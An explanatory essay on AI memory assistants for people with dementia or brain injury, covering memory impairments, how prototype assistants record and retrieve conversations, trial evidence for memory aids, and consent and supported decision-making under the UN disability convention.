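# Autonomy and consent when an AI assistant remembers for people with dementia or brain injury

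## Memory loss and what an AI assistant can take over

A memory assistant is an AI system that collects and stores information about a person's life and returns it later as answers or reminders. Many current designs record conversations, so someone who has forgotten what a doctor said can ask the assistant and get a short answer generated from a transcript of the appointment. Such a system is a kind of cognitive prosthesis, a device that partly makes up for an impaired mental ability.

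People with dementia or memory loss from a brain injury are among those with the most to gain from an AI assistant that remembers for them. Dementia is a decline in thinking and memory caused by Alzheimer's disease and several other brain diseases. It affected an estimated 57 million people in 2019, and *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast of 153 million by 2050. Many of these people would struggle to check what an assistant told them, or to recall that they had agreed to it, and most of the ethical and legal questions about memory assistants arise from these difficulties.

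### Kinds of memory and how they fail

Memory is a set of abilities that can fail separately. Episodic memory is memory for events in one's own life, such as yesterday's phone call or putting the keys in a drawer. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as what a kettle is for or what "invoice" means. Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right time. The BBC interviewed Pete Middleton for *Can AI make life easier for people with dementia?* five years after his diagnosis. He still knows how to write mobile phone apps, but he cannot remember where he put his phone.

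*Time-Based and Event-Based Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Disease* (Román-Caballero and Mioni, 2023) divides prospective memory, the least familiar of these abilities, into two parts. A person has to remember what they intend to do, such as take the blue tablet, and bring it to mind at the right moment without being prompted. The trigger may be a time, such as a doctor's appointment at four, or an event, such as passing the shop that sells milk. An alarm supplies the trigger, but it does not help someone who hears it and does not know what it is for.

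Román-Caballero and Mioni pooled 46 studies with 4,668 participants. People with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves a person largely independent, scored 0.89 standard deviations below healthy older people on tests of prospective memory, and people with Alzheimer's disease scored 1.45 below. Smaller studies tended to report bigger gaps, which suggests that journals favoured striking results, so the true differences are probably somewhat smaller, though still large. In *Evaluating Different Aspects of Prospective Memory* (Hernandez Cardenache, Burguera and colleagues, 2014), 48.6% of older adults with the form of mild cognitive impairment that mainly affects memory showed a deficit on a single test, compared with 10% of those with normal cognition.

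In Alzheimer's disease, memory of recent events usually goes first. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* attributes this to early degeneration in the medial temporal lobes, the inner parts of the brain that new episodic memories depend on. *Autobiographical Memory* reports a study of German nursing-home residents in which healthy residents and those with mild cognitive impairment remembered adulthood better than childhood, but those with moderate Alzheimer's disease did not. General knowledge lasts longer, though some people struggle to name objects early on.

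Other dementias begin with different symptoms. In semantic dementia, people lose the meanings of words but keep the sounds and grammar of speech, according to *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory*. Someone who no longer knows what a pharmacist is will get little use from an assistant's spoken answer that mentions one. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia typically affects conduct and personality first, and the diagnostic criteria describe episodic memory as relatively spared. But *Can cognitive assessment really discriminate early stages of Alzheimer’s* found memory problems in a third to a half of these patients on most of its measures. A diagnosis is therefore a rough guide to what someone needs an assistant for.

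The effects of brain injury vary widely with the location of the damage. People often complain that they forget what they meant to do when distracted. Carlesimo, Formisano and colleagues (2010), in *Prospective Memory in Patients with Severe Closed-Head Injury*, asked patients and healthy volunteers to carry out intended actions while busy with another task, which impaired the patients' performance more than the volunteers'. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes V.B., a 24-year-old man who had suffered a severe head injury at the age of seven and had since taken a degree in philosophy. His main memory complaints were trouble keeping appointments and getting lost.

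### Decline, fluctuation and recovery

Alzheimer's disease gets worse along a fairly similar path from one person to the next. Mild cognitive impairment is less predictable. On average, roughly one person in ten goes on to develop dementia each year, according to Román-Caballero and Mioni, and some never do. A brain injury does its main damage at once, and many people then improve over months or years, though often incompletely. V.B. does not fit that course neatly. Nobody reported significant cognitive problems soon after his injury, and he described his memory difficulties to doctors some 16 years later, when he saw them about epileptic seizures.

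Ability also varies within a single day. In *AI to Support Everyday Life for People with Dementia*, Dixon quotes a person who can read 14-point type at eight in the morning but needs 24-point by four in the afternoon. A morning test may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same person can use a device in the evening.

People also differ in how much of their own loss they notice. Unawareness of one's own impairment is called anosognosia. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term more than a century ago for patients who did not know that damage to the right side of the brain had impaired their movement. Estimates of the prevalence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's dementia range from 20% to 80%, and *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* attributes this range to differences in method and in how ill the patients were. It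 generally worsens as the disease advances, but it can appear as early as mild cognitive impairment.

Anosognosia is often partial, so a person may admit to trouble with one thing and deny trouble with another. Memory is the cognitive difficulty people most commonly fail to notice, according to *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness*. Some patients describe their deficits accurately but show no concern and behave as if they had none. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* places this condition on the same continuum as anosognosia. Such a person might agree that a memory aid is a good idea and never think to consult it. Denial can look like anosognosia but have a different cause. Prigatano, Russell and Meites (2024), in *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases*,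 describe two people with mild cognitive impairment who both under-reported their memory problems. One had classic anosognosia. The paper uses the other case to argue that emotion and circumstance can also keep people from admitting to a loss, and that clinicians should measure denial separately.

### How a memory assistant works

The work has five steps: capture, extraction, storage, retrieval and answer. Two recent prototypes illustrate them. Jawaid and colleagues built REMORA for people with memory loss, and it runs on an ordinary phone or web browser. *Your Home Remembers* (Sant, Luque and colleagues, 2026) presents a household assistant that runs on a tablet. The paper's motivating example is a visit at which a physician explains a diagnosis and a medicine to an older adult and a relative. Suppose the older adult wants to know the dose some days later.

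Capture is the recording itself. With the household assistant, the user names the conversation and presses a button, and the tablet sends the audio off in chunks. Both prototypes display a sign while they record, which lets everyone else in the room know they are being recorded.

At the extraction step, software turns the speech into text and works out who said what. It can get the speaker wrong, which matters because the words alone may not show whether a doctor named a dose or a neighbour guessed at it. The household assistant labels the speakers separately in each chunk, and a language model then matches the labels across chunks using clues such as people introducing themselves or addressing one another by name. REMORA also has a language model pick out what someone may need later: tasks, appointments, conditional instructions, names, decisions, and where people have put things.

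REMORA stores each such item as one entry. The entry holds the time, the speaker, the exact words, a short summary, the names and tags that the model found, a pointer to the transcript, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Jawaid and colleagues first split this material across three databases and found that an item the user had deleted from one could still surface from another. They moved everything into one database so that a deletion removes every trace at once. After a correction, REMORA uses the new version in future answers but keeps the old one on file.

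Retrieval finds the entries that bear on a question. No single kind of search will do. Matching by meaning copes when the user asks about "tablets" and the transcript has "medicine", and it does badly with "What was the tablet called?", where the answer is a rare brand name. "What did she say yesterday?" has almost no topic at all, only a speaker and a date. REMORA therefore runs several searches (by wording, by meaning, by the people and things involved, by how recent or near an item is) and merges the ranked lists. Each entry's score is

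S = Σ 1 / (60 + r),

where r is the entry's rank on a list and the sum runs over the lists that contain it. Jawaid and colleagues chose this rule so that an entry which only one search finds can still get through. It can, but the arithmetic favours agreement. An entry that tops one list and is missing from the rest scores 1/61, about 0.016, while an entry that comes twentieth on two lists scores 2/80, or 0.025. A good deal depends on how many entries the system passes on to the last step.

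A language model receives the question and the top entries and is instructed to answer using only these. In REMORA, another step then shortens the reply to the few words the user needs, and the screen shows the conversation it came from. If no entry supports an answer, the system is meant to reply that the memory is not available. Sant and colleagues caution that an answer based on stored evidence can still be wrong, since the recording, the search or the wording may be at fault.

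### What separates it from a notebook

People with poor memories have long written things down, and a notebook works for many of them. But Jawaid and colleagues note that the user must notice that something matters, interrupt the conversation, and write it down correctly. Noticing is the hardest step for a person with memory loss, because it means remembering that something is worth remembering. An assistant that records automatically removes all three steps, but it also takes over several decisions that the notebook's owner used to make.

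An assistant that remembers for someone also takes over some of the choice about what to keep. People choose what to write in a notebook, whereas REMORA keeps what fits its list of categories and drops greetings and small acknowledgements because they clutter the search. A remark such as "I did enjoy today" would probably not fit the list. The rule is sensible for finding lost documents, but it means that someone else has decided which parts of a day are worth recalling, and a user with failing episodic memory may have no other record of the rest.

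An assistant may also change the wording of what it records. A doctor's "you could try it with food if it upsets your stomach" might come back as "take with food", which is shorter and easier to follow but turns a conditional suggestion into an instruction. REMORA keeps the original words beside the summary for this reason. The household assistant stores whole passages of transcript, so it changes less, but a language model still words its replies.

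An assistant can also offer reminders without being asked, whereas a notebook helps only when its owner opens it. REMORA offers an unrequested cue only when the conversation suggests a clear question, the store holds something relevant, and the cue would neither repeat what someone has just said nor speak another person's information aloud. The BBC describes Simon, an app in testing that uses location and could remind a user of a PIN when they arrive at the bank. Unrequested reminders may be the most valuable function for someone whose prospective memory has failed, but they also mean that software partly determines what comes to the person's mind and when.

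An assistant with access to a user's accounts could also act on the user's behalf, by moving an appointment or reordering a prescription. REMORA and the household assistant do neither, but adding these abilities would take little engineering work. A mistaken entry could then have consequences before anyone had read it.

### People who use such tools now

Most of what people with dementia use today is simpler than this. Bobby Redman, a retired psychologist in Australia, was diagnosed with frontotemporal dementia in 2015. Dementia Australia's *Exploring the ethics of technology and AI in dementia care* describes how an AI-powered device reminds her every 90 minutes to drink some water and stretch her legs, and an alarm plays her own recorded voice calling her "lazy bones" and telling her to get up. Sensors log when she leaves her bed or goes to the toilet. She studies the log herself, because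 she knows from her profession that a change in routine is an early sign of trouble. She also set the prompts herself, and she reports feeling safe.

Carole Greig, who is 71 and lives alone in London, has used AI glasses at about half a dozen trial sessions. Elton (2026), in *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, watched her make tea while a voice from the glasses told her when to pour and where to find the milk. Greig copes well by herself but is thinking of what she may need later, and she compares the device to a live-in carer who will answer any question. The help Elton saw was with the task in front of her and did not use a stored record of her past. The digital diary of the Florence Project in Australia, which the BBC describes, is closer to a full memory assistant. It draws on transcribed conversations with the user and might show a new carer's photograph beside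 the time of the visit. After about a decade of work, the team is testing prototypes.

There are few public accounts so far of people with dementia relying on an AI system to remember their own past, and none can substitute for a trial.

### The ability that would do the checking

A user with ordinary memory who gets a wrong answer about last week will often notice, because it clashes with what they remember. Jawaid and colleagues point out that the user of a memory assistant lacks this protection, because the assistant is there to make up for impaired recollection. They also observe that people with early memory loss keep much of their ability to act on a detail once they have it. This is why the assistant can help them, and also why a false answer can harm them, since they will act on it competently.

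Provenance, a link from the answer to the stored conversation it came from, is a partial remedy. It lets the user check the answer against the transcript, but not the transcript against what was actually said. If the transcript has "fifty" where the doctor said "fifteen", the answer and its source will agree. A user can still ask someone who was there, look at the label on the bottle, or sense that an answer is absurd, but these checks require either another person or a suspicion that something is wrong. A user with anosognosia, who is unaware of their own impairment, lacks that suspicion. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) warns that people may increasingly depend on others to interpret and act on these systems' output.

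Memory loss also complicates consent. People can usually reconsider and withdraw their consent because they remember giving it, but someone who has forgotten the conversation cannot reconsider it. Each morning, they may think the recording device belongs to a stranger. The best evidence that they agreed may be a file stored in the assistant itself.

Two invented people, Ruth and Daniel, will illustrate these problems. Ruth is 74 and has early Alzheimer's disease. She lives alone and has a daughter nearby. Daniel is 34 and has a severe memory impairment after a brain injury. He reasons well, and his memory is improving.

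Suppose Daniel and Ruth each agree on Monday to let an assistant record their conversations, and on Friday neither remembers agreeing. If Daniel is given the reasons again, he can work through them and reach a decision as sound as Monday's, though he may forget that one too. In a year he may be able to remember his decision. Ruth may manage the same reasoning this Friday, with more time and perhaps her daughter's help, but in two years, when she would need the assistant more, she may be unable to.

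## Checking whether memory aids help

Whether Daniel or Ruth should agree to a memory assistant depends partly on whether it would help. Hardly anyone has tested that directly, apart from early pilots such as REMORA's. Most trials have looked at simpler aids that do part of a memory assistant's job, such as pagers, phone reminders and wearable cameras. Their results are more encouraging for people like Daniel than for people like Ruth.

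### Pagers and cameras after brain injury

NeuroPage is a British service that sends people reminders at prearranged times, originally through a pager. Its main trial enrolled 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation, most of them after a head injury or a stroke. For two weeks the researchers recorded how well each person managed everyday activities such as taking medicine and keeping appointments. They then gave pagers to one randomly chosen group for seven weeks while the other group waited, and afterwards the groups swapped.

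The swap matters because people often improve in the months after a brain injury, with or without help. If the pager is responsible for a change, the waiting group should stay roughly where it was until it gets the pager. More than 80% of those who finished the 16 weeks were significantly more successful at their activities with the pager than at the start. This is a strong result, though it probably overstates the benefit a little because it leaves out anyone who dropped out.

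Most of those who improved were still doing better seven weeks after returning the pager. Presumably, getting the same message at the same hour had turned some tasks into habits. This would suit Daniel, who may need an aid for a year and then need it less. But a pager only works when someone knows in advance what the person will have to remember. Daniel could use one to remind him to take a tablet at eight every evening, but not to recall what the neurologist said on Tuesday.

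In *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system*, Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2005) later analysed the 63 participants with traumatic brain injury separately. By then a British health authority had turned NeuroPage into a nationwide commercial service. *Preliminary report of a NeuroPage service within a health care system* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2003) describes the service's first 40 clients, who were aged 14 to 81. Traumatic brain injury was their most common diagnosis.

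A later trial, *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis*, also sent messages to people in its control condition, but not ones meant as reminders. This separates the effect of the reminders from the effect of regular contact. The original trial could not do this because its waiting group had no pagers.

SenseCam, a small camera that hangs from the neck, is closer to a memory assistant in one respect, because it takes photographs without the wearer having to decide anything. The wearer looks through the pictures later. In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, Browne, Berry and colleagues tested it with one patient who had difficulty retrieving memories. The patient reviewed pictures of recent events over two weeks, did the same with a written diary for comparison, and took recall tests for up to six months. The patient recalled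 significantly more details with the pictures than with the diary. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data* describes a similar case, in which a diary helped a person with amnesia remember events only in the short term, while SenseCam also helped in the long term.

Single cases cannot show how many other people would benefit. *Usefulness of Wearable Cameras as a Tool to Enhance Chronic Disease Self-Management* found just one randomised trial, of 16 people with brain injuries. All had seven weeks of goal-management training, which teaches people to stop and check what they are meant to be doing. Those who also viewed SenseCam images improved more in cognitive skills.

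These camera studies support rehearsal, since people remembered more on their own after going over the same pictures several times. None of the studies tested whether a user could look up a fact when they needed it, which is the main thing a memory assistant offers.

### Reminders and cameras in dementia

Dementia is a harder case for any aid, because the ability to learn a new device declines along with the memory it is supposed to support. For a long time there was also very little evidence. In *Assistive technology for memory support in dementia*, a Cochrane review (a systematic review with strict rules about which studies count), Van der Roest, Wenborn and colleagues (2017) searched for randomised trials up to November 2016 and found none that qualified. They therefore could not determine whether the aids work.

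In *Electronic Memory Aids for People With Dementia Experiencing Prospective Memory Loss*, King and Dwan (2019) accepted weaker study designs and found 16 studies. Two of these showed that people with dementia can learn to use electronic memory aids, but King and Dwan concluded that the benefits were not well established. Cornelius and colleagues' (2025) review of digital tools for managing one's own dementia suggests that the evidence had not improved much since. Samples were small, and only one of the six randomised trials reported how large its effects were.

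*Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2022) reports one of the more informative trials, led by Michael Scullin of Baylor University. Fifty-two people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, aged 75 on average, learned to use a phone app for four weeks, either a reminder app or a voice recorder into which they could speak what they intended to do. The researchers also set tasks, such as phoning the laboratory on particular days, and participants carried out about 52% of them. In questionnaires and interviews, participants reported large improvements compared with when they started.

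Every participant had an aid, so nobody knows how many of those phone calls they would have remembered without one. The reported improvement may partly reflect a month of working on the problem with sympathetic researchers. People who used their app more also did better, even after the researchers allowed for age, cognition and experience with phones, though motivation could still explain both. The reminder app was ahead in the first week and the recorder app in the fourth. With so few people this may be a fluke, but a one-week test would have favoured a different app from a four-week test. The University of Texas at Austin describes a larger follow-on trial that aims to recruit 200 people.

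For most families, the realistic alternative to a device is a paper calendar. *Metamemory* describes a comparison of the two by El Haj and colleagues, with 22 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The group with a smartphone calendar missed fewer planned events than the group with a paper one. In *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*, Hackett, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tested a reminder app in a laboratory with ten people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Participants completed more tasks with the app and did less checking. Without the app, those who checked more also completed more tasks. The app seems to have replaced checking as a strategy, which could be a problem if they later had to manage without it.

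The largest test of a reminder app is SMART4MD, which Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026) report in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*. It ran for 18 months in Spain and Sweden with 1,078 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a relative or friend who helped them. Half the pairs received a tablet with games, photographs, and reminders for medicines and appointments, while the other half received only their usual care.

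The app improved quality of life by 0.75 points on a scale from 13 to 52, or about 0.15 standard deviations. This effect is small and depends on the method of analysis. The researchers' original protocol called for comparing changes in score, and that comparison showed no significant difference (P = 0.45). The app also did not clearly help people take their medicines, which was its most obvious purpose. Nurses tracked two medicines. At 18 months, 47% of people with the app were taking both as prescribed, compared with 39% of people without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

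About 40% of participants in each group dropped out. Those who stayed did not necessarily use the app much. The median user opened it 125 times in the first year, or about once every three days. People who opened it more often had better results, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

The SenseCam studies in Alzheimer's disease are much smaller, but their results are more encouraging. In *The use of a wearable camera improves autobiographical memory*, Woodberry, Browne and colleagues worked with six people with mild to moderate disease who wore the camera during significant events. Every two days for two weeks, the researchers tested each person's memory of an event and then went through the pictures with them. They tested recall again one and three months later. Another trial compared SenseCam with a conventional memory-training programme and a written diary, over six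 weeks of twice-weekly sessions. The SenseCam group remembered their own past better than the other groups, and still did six months later. But someone has to spend hours going through the pictures with the person, which is a problem for Ruth because she lives alone.

### The ATTILA trial

Reminders are only a small part of the technology that social services install for people with dementia. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, tested the full range in a trial called ATTILA. Between 2013 and 2016 they recruited 495 people in 11 local authority areas in England, most of them aged 80 or over, who had dementia or similar difficulties and qualified for social care. Everyone had their needs assessed. The trial randomly assigned 248 people to receive every device that seemed appropriate,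 with services to respond to alarms. The other 247 could have only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. The main outcome was how long people stayed out of residential care, and 200 of the 495 had moved into it by the end.

The full technology package made no clear difference to the rate at which people moved into care. The hazard ratio, which compares that rate between the two groups, was 0.84, meaning the rate was 16% lower with the full package. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a 37% reduction to a 12% increase.

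The unadjusted ratio was 0.75 and narrowly missed statistical significance. By chance, though, the technology group was less impaired at the start. Its average score for difficulty with daily activities was 19.5, against 20.4 in the control group, and this score strongly predicted who would go into care. Adjusting for it raised the ratio to 0.84. The technology group also averaged 18.7 on a 30-point cognitive test, against 16.9 in the control group, which was a bigger imbalance relative to the spread of scores. The adjustment covered only daily activities, so the true effect may be even smaller than 0.84 suggests.

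The reasons for moving into care did differ between the groups. Fourteen people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage daily activities, against 29 of the controls, and five moved because of wandering, against 13. But safety concerns led to 12 moves in the technology group and only 4 in the control group, even though much of the equipment was meant to improve safety. Howard and colleagues suggest that the devices may have made people more aware of dangers in the home. A daughter might not know for months that a door was opening at 3 a.m., but if a sensor reports it, she may decide that her mother can no longer live alone. The numbers are small, and some differences will arise by chance when so many reasons are compared. Still, a memory assistant that logs every repeated question could have the same effect.

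The ATTILA trial is a poor guide to memory aids in particular, partly because the devices people received often did not match the needs identified in their assessments. Earlier research had found that services under pressure to meet installation targets match equipment to people less accurately, and that assessors do not always understand the technology. ATTILA may therefore have tested badly chosen equipment. But this was how English social services worked at the time, so a family that gets a device in the same way should probably expect similar results.

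The other problem is that only 160 of the 888 installations (18%) were reminder or prompting devices, so at least 88 of the 248 people in the technology group received none. Safety devices made up 38%. This mix is roughly what one would expect from a programme for managing the risks of living at home, whose success Howard and colleagues measured by admissions to care. ATTILA is good evidence against assuming that more equipment means more independence, but it is little help in judging whether reminders work.

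Davies, Brini and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, followed the carers of ATTILA participants for six months and found no difference between the groups in burden, anxiety or depression.

### Whose rating counts

ATTILA's most troubling result was that the technology group had a worse quality of life by participants' own ratings. Participants filled in the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, and carers also filled it in on their behalf. By the participants' ratings, the technology group had 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years over two years. One quality-adjusted life year equals a year of full health, so the loss was equivalent to about 38 days of full health. The carers' ratings showed no difference.

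There are reasons to doubt that the technology made people's lives worse. Many participants' ratings were missing by the end, and the calculation did not adjust for their initial ratings. When the researchers compared changes from those initial ratings, they found no difference between the groups. The technology group's better cognition may also have made its members more aware of their difficulties, and so gloomier about them. But some participants and carers said in interviews that the equipment disrupted their daily lives, and a carer who lives elsewhere could easily miss that.

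SMART4MD shows how much quality-of-life scores can depend on who gives them. Before the trial began, people with mild cognitive impairment rated their own quality of life about 1.7 points higher than their carers rated it, a gap more than twice the size of the app's effect. The main result used a weighted average in which the person's own rating counted twice as much as the carer's. Taken separately at 18 months, neither set of ratings showed a significant benefit, though both favoured the app.

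How far to trust the user's or the carer's rating depends on the question. Someone with anosognosia may report that they never miss a tablet when the box is still full, so a pill count is better evidence than anyone's opinion. But the person who lives with the assistant's voice in the kitchen is the best judge of whether it is unpleasant. Averaging the two ratings can hide the case that matters most for autonomy, in which the carer is relieved and the user is unhappy.

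### CrossSense and other AI aids

CrossSense, the AI glasses that Carole Greig tried, won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026. The competition was for technology that helps people in the early stages of dementia live independently. According to the Alzheimer's Society's *£1m Longitude Prize awarded to AI smart glasses companion*, the developers trained the system on dozens of everyday activities.

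According to Elton's Big Issue article, a University of Sussex team tested the CrossSense glasses with 23 pairs, each a person with dementia and their carer. The share of household objects that the people with dementia could name rose from 46% to 82%, and was still 78% an hour after they took the glasses off. As of early December 2026, no paper or preprint of the study appears to be public. The best description of the method is in what seems to be the study's recruitment notice, Join Dementia Research's *Could smart-glasses help people living with dementia?* (2025). The plan was for two researchers to visit each person at home for a single session of up to two hours and set tasks with and without the glasses.

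The glasses label objects so that the wearer can read or hear the answer, which means the 82% partly measures whether participants used the labels. The 78% is more interesting because the labels had gone by then. But if the objects were the same each time, participants had already practised on them, and neither account mentions a group that practised without the glasses. An hour is also a short time over which to test memory. Naming a kettle uses semantic memory, while most of Ruth's questions to a memory assistant would be about episodic memories.

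The testing was not independent of the developers. Harris (2026), in *University of Sussex scientist part of the winning team*, identifies the neuropsychologist Julia Simner as both the project's lead scientist and the person who oversaw its testing. This is normal for an early product, and Harris is careful to report improvements in "some users". The Alzheimer's Society's *‘A friend in the house’* goes further, stating that three out of four people in trials reported a significant improvement in quality of life, but it does not give the number of people or identify the questionnaire. It also says the glasses remind people when to take their medication, whereas the company's chief executive told Elton that the assistant will not talk about medicines. A family thinking of buying the glasses would need to know which is right.

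They should learn more from a home pilot. The company told Saga Magazine (*The new AI glasses that could transform life for those with dementia*) that at least 20 pairs of people would each have the glasses for four weeks, starting in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to collect data from the glasses, regular check-ins through an app, questionnaires at the start, middle and end, and optional interviews. No results had appeared by early December. The plan as described has no comparison group, so it will provide better evidence of whether people keep wearing the glasses than of whether the glasses help. The company intends to start selling them in early 2027, for up to £1,000 plus about £50 a month.

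In *Innovation by Design*, De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026) evaluated the five finalists for the judges, independently of the teams. They welcome the attention the prize brought to a neglected field, but they think it is still unclear whether people with dementia can use these products confidently in real life and whether any benefit lasts.

*Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial of a simpler kind of assistant. The researchers recruited 30 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and gave half of them an Amazon Alexa device with a screen for 12 weeks. With a psychologist's help, each person in the device group and their care partner chose two or three goals, such as remembering appointments or cooking a favourite recipe, and the device gave prompts for them. Nine of the 15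 met or exceeded their goals, but the control group set no goals, so the psychologist's help may explain some of this success. The device group also reported using more memory strategies than the control group, though the difference was barely significant, and no other outcome differed. Users rated the system's usability at 56 out of 100, which the researchers call marginally acceptable.

More evidence should come from a trial of a home device meant to help people with cognitive impairment take their medication as prescribed, described in UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026). But that device is for managing medication, while CrossSense and the Alexa programme are for the task in hand or a goal chosen in advance. No trial as large as NeuroPage's, let alone SMART4MD's, has yet tested an assistant that answers questions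 about the user's own past.

### What to measure before relying on an aid

Until such trials exist, a clinician or a family can run a small test based on the studies above, counting the tasks the person completes. Ruth and her daughter might pick five things Ruth wants to manage, such as taking her evening tablet and turning up at her Thursday lunch club, and record them for two weeks without the assistant, as the NeuroPage researchers did. They would then use the assistant for at least a month, since Scullin's results changed between the first week and the fourth. Taking the assistant away again for a week would show whether any improvement depends on it. A pill count or a note from the lunch club is better evidence than anyone's impression. The comparison should be with the calendar Ruth already uses.

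Errors need separate attention. Older trials offer little help with them because a pager repeats whatever someone typed into it, whereas an AI assistant composes its answers and can get them wrong. The main measure is how many wrong answers the user acts on. Getting a television programme's name wrong does no harm, but giving a wrong dose even once is dangerous. Someone other than Ruth has to compare a sample of answers with the facts.

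A short test can also be falsely reassuring. If an assistant gives *n* answers without a harmful error, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose Ruth asks ten questions a day for four weeks and gets 280 answers without a harmful error. The true rate could still be as high as 3/280, or about 1.1%, which would mean a harmful error about every nine days. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that future questions resemble past ones. A new prescription or a hospital stay would break the second assumption.

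People also give up on aids, and trials can understate how often. Yiannis and colleagues reported 70% adherence, but they counted a goal as used after a single response in a week. In *AN APP FOR THAT Smartphone tech boosts prospective memory in MCI dementia* (International Council on Active Aging, 2021), Scullin says that people tend not to want pagers and similar devices long term, because they do only one thing and can make the user look impaired. He expects people to keep using phones longer, since they have other reasons to carry them. In *Partnering a Compensatory Application with Activity-Aware Prompting to Improve Use* (2022), Schmitter-Edgecombe, Brown and colleagues tried to increase use of a memory app by adding prompts that respond to what people are doing.

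Records of when someone stopped using a memory aid are more useful if they also include the reason. The battery in the CrossSense glasses lasts an hour, and a user who forgets to charge them may want help with charging. But a user who leaves them in a drawer because she dislikes being watched has expressed a preference, even if she never puts it into words.

The main trials barely measured the user's own sense of control. The EQ-5D has no question about it, and neither does the 13-item scale in SMART4MD. An assistant could get its user to take more of their tablets but leave them feeling managed, and neither questionnaire would necessarily show this. A few plain questions would be enough to check. Did the assistant remind you of things you wanted to do? Did it interrupt when you wanted to be left alone? Could you make it stop? Ruth should answer for herself, without her daughter in the room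 if she prefers, and soon after using the assistant, because by the end of the week she may not remember what it was like.

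## Who decides in law, and whether software can be a supporter

If Ruth's trial month with the assistant goes well, someone still has to decide whether she keeps it. Ordinarily that would be Ruth, but in most countries a court can give a guardian the power to make decisions for someone with dementia, and relatives often take over decisions without going to court. Both are forms of substitute decision-making. In supported decision-making, Ruth gets help with a decision but makes it herself. A memory assistant fits awkwardly into this scheme because Ruth has to decide whether to keep it and may also use it to help her decide.

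### Article 12 and the call to end guardianship

More than 190 states have ratified the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, according to the United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025). The United States has not. Kohn's *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (2021) nevertheless describes a worldwide movement to rewrite laws to encourage supported decision-making and restrict guardianship.

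Article 12 of the Convention gives people with disabilities legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and use them, for instance by signing a contract or refusing an operation. States must provide the support people need to use their legal capacity. They must also provide safeguards to ensure respect for the person's "rights, will and preferences" and to prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence.

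Article 12 does not mention guardianship. The National Disability Authority's *Realising Article 12 UNCRPD in Ireland* cites a suggestion that negotiators needed this ambiguity to agree on a text. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, later called on states to abolish guardianship and every other form of substitute decision-making in its *General comment No. 1* (2014). It said that offering supported decision-making alongside guardianship would not be enough. General comments carry weight with courts and governments but do not bind them.

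The Committee bases its argument on the difference between legal capacity and mental capacity, which is a person's actual skill at making decisions. Everyone's mental capacity varies with the circumstances, yet states remove legal capacity mostly from people with disabilities. Many use a functional test, which asks whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The Committee objects that states apply this test in a discriminatory way, and that the test assumes an assessor can see into someone else's mind. A man with no diagnosis can take out a ruinous loan without anyone examining his reasoning, but Ruth might lose control of her money if she applied for the same loan.

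When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after a serious effort, others must act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, not on what they think is in the person's best interests. The two standards can lead to different decisions about a memory assistant. Ruth's daughter might conclude that recording is in Ruth's best interests because it would keep her safer. But if Ruth has spent her life refusing to let anyone read her letters, the best interpretation of her will is probably that she would refuse to be recorded.

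The Committee has not softened its position since. *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (International Disability Alliance, 2025) records that the Committee told Finland and Canada in 2025 to eliminate substitute decision-making, and asked the European Union to press its member states to do the same. Finland already has a supported decision-making service, but the Committee found its scope too narrow and was concerned that many people remained under guardianship.

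### The dispute over hard cases

The main objection to abolition is that some people cannot make a decision however much support they get. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* (De Sabbata, 2020) collects the criticisms. Appelbaum objects that nobody could compel a person with dementia to accept help with money, health or housing, even one who could no longer cope. Dawson argues that the Committee never explains when reconstructing someone's likely wishes stops being support and becomes substitution. Scholten and Gather add that it can be hard to distinguish helping someone express a wish from steering them towards a different one.

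*Introduction and Background*, the opening chapter of a book on mental capacity and human rights, gives the example of Jess, a 76-year-old with advanced dementia whose son locks her in the laundry under the house to stop her wandering. She does not object, and she has always favoured him over her other children. The police find her malnourished and soiled. If Jess's preferences settle the matter and she has chosen her son as her supporter, it is unclear what would justify moving her. The chapter concludes that Article 12 permits a substitute decision as a last resort, because Jess's other human rights matter as much as her legal capacity.

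An abolitionist can reply that the police may arrest the son without anyone finding that Jess lacks capacity. The General Comment also requires a way for third parties to challenge a supporter who is not following the person's will. These measures deal with the son, but they don't settle where Jess will sleep next week. If she can tell people only that she wants her son, whoever finds her a room elsewhere has decided for her, whatever their title.

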